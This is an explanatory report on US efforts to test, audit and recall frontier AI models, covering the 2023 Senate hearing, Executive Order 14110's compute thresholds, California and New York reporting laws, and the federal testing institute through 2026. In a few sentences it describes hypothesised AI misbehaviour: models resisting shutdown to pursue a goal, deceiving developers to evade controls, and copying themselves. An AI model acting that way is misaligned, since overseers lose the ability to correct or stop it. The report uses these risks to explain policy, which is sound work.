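# Testing, auditing and recalling AI models: what the US Senate was asked for in 2023 and what followed

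## The July 2023 hearing and the powers the witnesses asked for

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company trains by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network can hold a conversation, write code and follow instructions. Nobody designs these abilities one by one, so a developer has to experiment to find out what its new model can do, including what harm it can do. People in the field call the most capable models of any period frontier models. In 2023, policymakers in Washington debated whether a company may release a frontier model on its own judgement or needs somebody else's agreement.

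On 25 July 2023, three AI researchers told the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law that powerful models should pass safety tests before release, be open to independent examination, and be taken off the market if they break the rules. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

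Senators Blumenthal and Hawley worried about different things. Blumenthal opened with the fear of a machine out of control and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency for AI. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations control the technology. He spent much of his time on Google's stake in Anthropic, on chips made in Taiwan, and on Kenyan contractors paid a few dollars an hour to clean up ChatGPT's output. Both were impatient with Congress, which they thought had failed to act on social media. Blumenthal closed by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room, though the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists only five senators as present.

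### Eight months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *The Future is Here* (2023), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the July session as the committee's fifth AI hearing of 2023. At the best known of the earlier hearings, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified to the same subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University. Altman supported licensing requirements, as the think tank CNAS (2023) noted the next day. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators, from both parties, who backed a federal AI agency at that hearing. But Montgomery disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals and asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

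On 21 July, four days before the second hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Biden, in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called the commitments "real" and "concrete". On the day of the hearing, Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

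The text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) supports Blumenthal better than Biden, though not on every point. It lists eight pledges by the companies, and a few are fairly definite. The companies said they would publish a report on each significant new model, including its limits and the safety evaluations done, and offer rewards to outsiders who found flaws. They would also commission red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from people inside and outside the company.

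The wording is weaker on the most serious dangers. The companies promised to "give significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hacking, and to models that copy themselves. They set no limit on how dangerous a model could be, and they did not say what a company would do after a bad test result. The pledges about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were already in use.

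The pledges are nearly unenforceable, because the document sets no penalties and provides for no inspector. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can sue a company that deceives the public, and breaking a public promise outright might count as deception. But a promise only to give something attention is hard to break. Both the companies and the White House presented the pledges as temporary. The companies intended them to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

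### What each witness feared most

Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the dangers of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias, loss of privacy and false information were already present. Systems that escape human control were further off, and he thought them too abstract to legislate for directly. He asked the senators to focus on the dangers two to three years ahead, when AI might help many more people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology.

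Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that a person cannot get from Google or a textbook, which is part of what protects the public. The study found that the models of mid-2023 could supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those figures give growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. Extrapolating from these trends, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. Near the end of the hearing, he said this could happen in 2025 or 2026, with some chance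 of 2024.

The forecast deserves some caution. It infers one dangerous skill from growth in the inputs to AI, and the relation between the two is not obvious. Amodei described the study publicly only in broad terms and offered senators the rest in private briefings, so outside readers could not check it. Because he made the forecast conditional on missing safeguards, a lack of attacks by 2026 would not refute it. Measurements of what the models can do would be relevant evidence, and he was more or less asking Congress to fund them.

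Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the training method behind these systems. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave most weight to the dangers of people using AI as a weapon and of AI systems escaping human control. He argued that loss of control could happen without any malice, because nobody can specify a goal without loopholes. A system pursuing a badly specified goal may resist being turned off, since that would stop it from reaching the goal. He had recently shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from between decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades.

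He named four things governments could act on: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match what people intend, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He told the senators, without showing the calculation, that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100".

Russell's main concern, as it had been for a decade, was how people can permanently keep control over machines more capable than themselves. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he was more doubtful than the other two witnesses about the technology of the day. He thought large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were only one part of what general intelligence requires, and that more data and computing power would probably not supply the rest. He was still worried, because developers could not explain how their models worked inside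 and did not know what goals the models had picked up from imitating human writing. He pointed out that in aviation and nuclear power, providers must show that a product meets safety criteria before they can sell it.

### What they asked for

The table sets out the main requests, as they appear in the written statements and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the questioning.

| Proposal | What it meant | Who backed it |
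|---|---|---|
| Tests | New models must pass a battery of safety tests during development and before release. | Amodei; Bengio and Russell also wanted safety checks before deployment |
| Audits | Independent outsiders examine models for potential harm. | Bengio; Amodei, who asked for "testing and auditing" together |
| Licences | Companies need government permission to provide or work with highly capable systems. | Bengio and Russell |
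| New agency | One federal body writes and enforces rules for AI. | Bengio and Russell; Amodei was open to a new or an existing agency |
| Kill switch | A provider must be able to shut a system down, and must do so if the system copies itself or breaks into other computers. | Russell; Amodei agreed when asked |
| Recall | A system that breaks the rules leaves the market until its developer can show that it will not happen again. | Russell; Amodei agreed when asked |

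The witnesses' requests overlapped only in part. Amodei did not ask for licences, although his proposed rule that no model may go on sale without passing its tests comes close to licensing. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department with little regulatory power, as the overseer. Recall was Russell's idea. Bengio asked instead for bans, backed by criminal law, on systems with dangerous capabilities. He came closest to endorsing recall at the end of the hearing, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities. Russell named an agency and the removal of offending systems from the market, and Bengio offered his own suggestion "in addition to" those.

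The chair, Blumenthal, also observed that airlines report accidents to the government, while an AI company that discovered an alarming failure could keep it to itself. He asked whether the witnesses would favour a duty to report such failures, and all three nodded. Russell added that a recall would need such reports, since a regulator has to learn of a fault before it can act on it.

### Hearing, bill, statute, order

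At a hearing, members of Congress question witnesses and put the answers on record. They cannot change the law there, so this hearing gave companies no new duties. The witnesses testified under oath, and Blumenthal said he wanted to use what they said to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, the text of a proposed law, but most bills go no further. To become law, a bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical words, and then the president has to sign it or two thirds of each chamber have to vote to override a veto. Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills lapse when it ends. A few weeks before the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have denied AI companies that protection so that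 people could sue them. Blumenthal saw private lawsuits as a check on regulators, which in his experience often end up serving the industries they oversee. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A statute is a bill that has become law. It can create an agency, fund it, set fines and define crimes, and it binds companies whether they agree or not. It stays in force until it expires, Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Statutes are slow, so Russell and Bengio wanted one that set up an agency and let the agency write the detailed rules. Russell gave the example of European legislators drafting the EU's AI Act, who had to add a new section for large language models because they had not had them in mind when they began.

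An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, is much quicker because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. But it has to rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives. A president can order NIST to study AI models, because NIST's job is to study and measure things, but cannot use an order alone to give NIST the power to fine a company or ban its product. The next president can also revoke the order without a vote in Congress.

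A voluntary agreement is weaker still, since a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign or, in most cases, withdraw later. Some of the witnesses' requests were therefore harder to grant than others. The government can begin testing with an order and a cooperative company, but it needs legal authority to take a product off the market against its maker's will. If no existing statute provides that authority, only Congress can grant it.

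### One imaginary model, from training to withdrawal

These powers are easy to confuse, partly because the witnesses sometimes confused them too. To see how they differ, suppose a company called Alder is training a frontier model called Heron.

Training Heron takes months and an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations is its training compute. Regulators like this number because a company can estimate it before training, when no one yet knows what the model will be able to do. Bengio wanted developers to register any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

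Testing means measuring what Heron can and will do. Halfway through training and again before release, specialists ask it to help with the difficult steps of making a pathogen, then score its answers. If Heron does alarmingly well but the law attaches no consequence to that result, Alder can read the report and release Heron anyway.

An audit covers more than a test. An outsider checks Heron, or Alder itself, against a stated standard. The auditor might check whether the company tested the version it means to sell or an earlier one, whether it left out bad results, and whether a thief could copy the weights. Alder could fail an audit because of poor security even if its model scores well on every test. Like the tester, the auditor only reports, and nobody has to act on the findings unless a law requires it.

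A licence is permission that Alder must hold before it trains or releases Heron. Alder has to apply for the licence and justify it, and if the government does nothing, Alder cannot release Heron.

The power to block can exist without any licence. In that case, Alder may release Heron whenever it chooses unless officials stop it beforehand with a legal order. They have to notice the danger in time, and they will probably have to defend the order in court. When Amodei said that new models "should have to pass" tests, he left open whether he was asking for this kind of power or for something like a licence. His company, Anthropic, was more explicit later. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would let officials stop or postpone the release of a model that threatened a catastrophe.

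Now suppose that Heron passes its tests and goes on sale, and three weeks later users find a way to phrase questions so that it gives them the pathogen instructions. Amodei expected cases like this because the science of testing was so young. A recall is a binding legal order to Alder to withdraw Heron until it has fixed the fault. A kill switch is a technical mechanism that Alder keeps ready and can use without waiting for an official, for instance if Heron starts copying itself onto other computers. A recall order might require Alder to use the switch, but a country could require a kill switch without having a recall law, or the reverse.

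All of this assumes that Heron runs on computers Alder controls and that customers reach it over the internet. Alder can then watch how people use Heron, cut off anyone who abuses it, change the model or turn it off. If Alder had published the weights, making Heron an open-weight model, anyone could have downloaded a copy and run it on their own computer. Amodei warned the senators that after this kind of uncontrolled release, a model is "entirely out of your hands". A recall order would still bind Alder, but it would not delete the copies other people had downloaded.

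## Finding out which models exist: Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rules

Every power the witnesses described depends on officials knowing which models exist. Nobody outside a data centre can see what a company is training inside it. Until Alder announces Heron or puts it on sale, officials have no particular reason to suspect that it exists, and so no chance to test it first. A government that wants to test models before release therefore has to define the models it cares about, precisely enough for a company to tell whether it has one, and then require those companies to report them.

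It is hard to define which models companies must report. Most AI models do harmless work such as sorting photographs, and under a loose definition officials would receive too many reports about them, but a tight definition may miss a model the government needs to know about. Companies also need to be able to apply the definition before a model is finished, or the government will learn of the model too late to follow its training.

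On 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which tackled both jobs in its section 4.2.

### What section 4.2 required

The reporting rules targeted "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the published text of the order, defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition also covers models that could easily be modified to do these things, and it applies even if the developer has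 added safeguards against misuse.

A developer cannot apply that definition before training, so the order used training compute instead. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and their subject is more directly related to the danger.

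Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, whether or not they were training anything. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run reaches 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. In practice, clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The cluster reports gave Commerce a partial check on the model reports, since it could question a company that owned such a cluster but declared no model.

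Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to use the act within 90 days to make developers report "on an ongoing basis".

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. NIST, where the administration soon set up an AI Safety Institute, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests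 they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

The reporting rules did not require a model to pass any test. Alder would have had to report an alarming result to Commerce and describe its response, but it could still have released Heron. Before the NIST guidance existed, the order did not clearly oblige a company to test its models, since it required only the results of testing "that the company has conducted". In principle, this gave developers a reason not to test. It probably mattered little for the companies that had promised the White House in July that they would do red-teaming, but a less careful newcomer could have complied by reporting that it had no results.

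Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Biden based this requirement on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency.

### Which side of the line a model falls on

Developers estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

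training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold.

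The method of counting operations can determine whether a model near the threshold has to be reported. Commerce later specified that one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations. If a company counted the pair as one, the trillion-parameter model's total would be 6 × 10^25, below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula has to use the smaller number. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25.

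The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the model to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts. The order did not settle whether this stage counted towards the 10^26 threshold.

Distillation is a bigger gap in the reporting rules. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up many of the large one's skills. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. The order does not count the large model's compute towards the small one's total.

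Over time, a fixed threshold would also cover more and more models while excluding some that are as capable as those it was meant for. Even at the lowest growth rates for chips that Amodei gave the subcommittee, training compute would multiply by about 2.8 each year, so the maker of the 400-billion-parameter model would exceed the threshold with its next model a year later. But if training methods also kept improving at the rate he gave, a developer in late 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2023 using only about 1.25 × 10^25.

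A threshold based directly on capability would treat a distilled model like any other model with the same skills, and it would exclude a huge model that could do nothing dangerous. But the developer would first have to test the model to learn whether the rules applied to it. Developers could also disagree in good faith about whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier to making a weapon, as the order puts it.

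A threshold can also be based on spending. New York's legislators at first combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A spending test spares universities and small firms. Because chips get cheaper, a fixed sum also buys more computing each year, so it stays closer to the frontier than a fixed number of operations. But it misses dangerous models that cost little to train, and companies have some freedom in deciding which costs belong to which model. New York dropped the spending test from the final version of the law.

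Compute looks like the best available trigger for a first report, mainly because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger, so a sensible regulator would use it to decide which developers to question and rely on test results for anything more serious. Section 4.2 roughly follows this approach.

### The Commerce rule and the objection to it

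On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a formal rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would set up a permanent reporting system.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to tell the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that was under way or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions on the subjects in the order, to be answered within 30 days. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

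The proposal changed some of the order's terms. It counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but applied the computing threshold to "any AI model training run". A company might therefore have argued that two separate runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each stayed below the threshold. The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey.

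The reporting burden was light. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It also acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so in its first year the threshold mostly served as an early warning about future models.

The legal dispute was about the order's reliance on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, drew attention to this reliance. The objection is that Congress gave the president power to collect information in order to administer the Act, which is about industrial supply, while a general-purpose chatbot is mostly a civilian product. By this argument, if a president can demand permanent reports on a chatbot's safety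 because the armed forces might use it too, he can do the same to almost any industry, and Congress never voted for that.

The department answered that the act expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and that the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. It wrote that makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also argued that the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate the development of more such models, which is an unusual purpose for a safety rule but fits the act well.

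The wording of the act seems to give the government a fairly strong case for asking about clusters, training plans and the security of weights. But questions about whether a commercial model can copy itself are further from industrial supply, and a permanent reporting system goes further than an occasional industry survey. The argument concerned only the power to ask questions, and a power to ban a model would have been much harder to find in the same passages.

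President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its proposed rule, so the rule was not binding. The department could still have tried to finish it under the Defense Production Act, which remained in force, but no final rule appears to have followed. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, encourages developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models 30 days before public release, according to Defense One (2026), and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance.

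### The reporting duties that exist now

The binding duties moved to the states. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A year earlier he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

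New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment with the final wording on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Much of that wording matches California's law. The table compares the revoked order with the two state laws, based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

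| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models); owners of large clusters | Developers above 10^26; more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| When a new model comes to light | While the developer plans or trains it | At release, in a public report | At release, in a public report |
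| Risk test results | Sent to Commerce | Large developers publish summaries | As in SB 53 |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty for a reporting failure | None in the order itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

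Both state laws fix one of the order's gaps by counting all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the compute of the original training run. Neither deals with distillation. They also omit the order's reports on clusters and its lower threshold for biological models, so a model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations, which the order covered, falls outside both laws.

The biggest loss in finding out which models exist is early notice. Under Biden's order, officials would have learned about Heron while Alder was still planning it. Under SB 53, Alder doesn't have to publish its report on Heron until it makes Heron available to others. If only Alder's own engineers use Heron, Alder doesn't have to publish a report on it at all. Large developers do have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic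 risks from internal use. The law defines those as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

California requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Heron's weights and nobody was hurt, Alder would owe the state no incident report, even if it noticed the theft. The rule on deception is stricter, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

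The $500 million revenue threshold is questionable too. Only large developers, those above the threshold, must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The fines in the table also apply only to them. Revenue is easy to check, but a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold. California's lawmakers seem to have known that their definitions might not last. They told the state's Department of Technology to review them every year from 2027 and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

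New York goes further than California in identifying developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state will publish a list of those who have filed. The statement must name the company's main owners and three contacts, and the company must pay a share of the office's costs. The published list will be close to a register of developers, although it doesn't have to include their models. The act gives officials no ground for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement is not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A firm could afford to pay this to stay off the list, though the publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

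The office that runs the system is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and can add reporting requirements by regulation. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as starting in 2027. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

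In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court has yet to rule on the allegations. They concern the stage before release, when SB 53 gives officials the least information.

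The Trump administration has tried to replace the state duties. A December 2025 order (White House, 2025) told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order alone could not cancel those laws, and the commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, would need an existing statute that gives it power over AI models. Congress could override the states directly. A bipartisan House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would do so for three years while imposing federal disclosure duties on large developers. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

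## Building a federal testing body: the AI Safety Institute and its 2025 renaming

Even if Alder tells the government that it is training Heron, officials can do little with this information unless some of them can judge what Heron might do. In July 2023, the senators heard two ideas about who should make that judgment.

Amodei told the subcommittee that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, and that wide release created the risk. So he asked Congress to fund measurement and research on how to measure, and named NIST as one possible recipient. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal wanted a new agency and did not mind whether it was an administration or an office, so long as it had "real enforcement power" and enough resources. He hoped it would test and audit models itself and research defences against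 AI systems that had escaped control.

The two ideas fit together, since a regulator needs measurements and Amodei wanted them so that safety rules would be meaningful. The United States created a body to do the measuring but did not create the regulator.

### An institute inside NIST

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and during the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST. The White House said AISI would write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and run its own evaluations. It would also write technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, which regulators at other agencies could use when making and enforcing rules.

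Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, became the institute's first director in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump took office. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend, joined as head of AI safety. He still held that post in July 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article that argues for a stronger testing body. It was published by Transformer, a news site whose main funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

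Congress played no part in creating AISI and still has not formally authorized it, as FedScoop points out. AISI could not demand a copy of a model, inspect a company's computers or delay a release. The only compulsory power in Biden's order, to require reports, went to the Commerce Secretary, and a different bureau of the department handled them. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden told AISI to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only if the companies cooperated.

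### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards".

It is hard to tell which standards Lutnick meant, because AISI's guidelines were voluntary and Trump had already revoked Biden's order. The statement gives no example of censorship either. Lutnick also argued that the government should use its scientific expertise to understand what AI systems can do and find their weaknesses. That reason makes more sense, but it supports keeping the institute, which he did.

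The institute's tasks changed more than its legal position. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. The list of tasks no longer included discrimination, privacy or the labelling of AI-generated content. It also did not mention loss of human control, which Bengio and Russell feared most. The wording does not rule it out, but such a risk is difficult to demonstrate before it happens.

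Several of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways for someone to get in or take control), and to track international competition in AI. It was also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Defending American companies is an awkward assignment for a testing body, because if CAISI finds a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could use that evidence against the company.

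The statement also calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. This may reflect a friendlier attitude to companies, though Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already given AISI much the same role in arranging tests with developers. AISI had also dealt with national security before, but Lutnick made it the central subject and dropped most of the others.

CAISI stayed inside NIST. It still relied on voluntary agreements with developers and helped industry write voluntary standards. It had no more power than AISI to obtain a model or stop its release.

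Critics saw the loss of the word "safety" as a retreat, while others were relieved that the body had survived. MacKenzie welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie seems to have been right about tests of weapons and hacking skills. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden. But the critics have the better case on everything else AISI was meant to cover.

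On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI was renamed again that autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks barely changed. The list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI" and two references to a particular NIST laboratory removed.

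The new name could mislead newcomers, because AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while CAISSI tests current commercial models. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and NIST's own page uses CAISI in one of its headlines.

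### Leadership and control in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving no permanent replacement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in early November.

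Control of CAISI was meanwhile moving towards the White House. At about the time Burns was hired and removed, Lutnick had invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

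The next month, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The two accounts agree on the general direction of the change, but the details may be wrong because both rely on unnamed officials and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

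Critics of the move fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Its defenders reply that a small office gains influence, and maybe money, by being close to the president. The treatment of CAISI's publications supports the critics. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of several testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House about the reports on 26 June. He noted that the halt came soon after Trump's Executive Order 14409, which gave instructions on AI security to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies (Budd, 2026).

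The halt may not have been complete. NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI may have finished it just before the order to stop, or the order may have exempted Chinese models. If Chinese models were exempt, Americans could read the government's findings on them but not on the American models that most Americans use. Either way, if CAISI's findings on American models stay private, outsiders can't check whether officials are altering them.

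CAISI also had little say in the government's biggest AI decision of that summer, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence and that a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders decided the outcome.

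### A small budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it had about $15 million to spend that year. The think tank IFP considers this too little for the work the administration has assigned to CAISI, which includes developing tests, tracking developments in AI and bringing experts into government. Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

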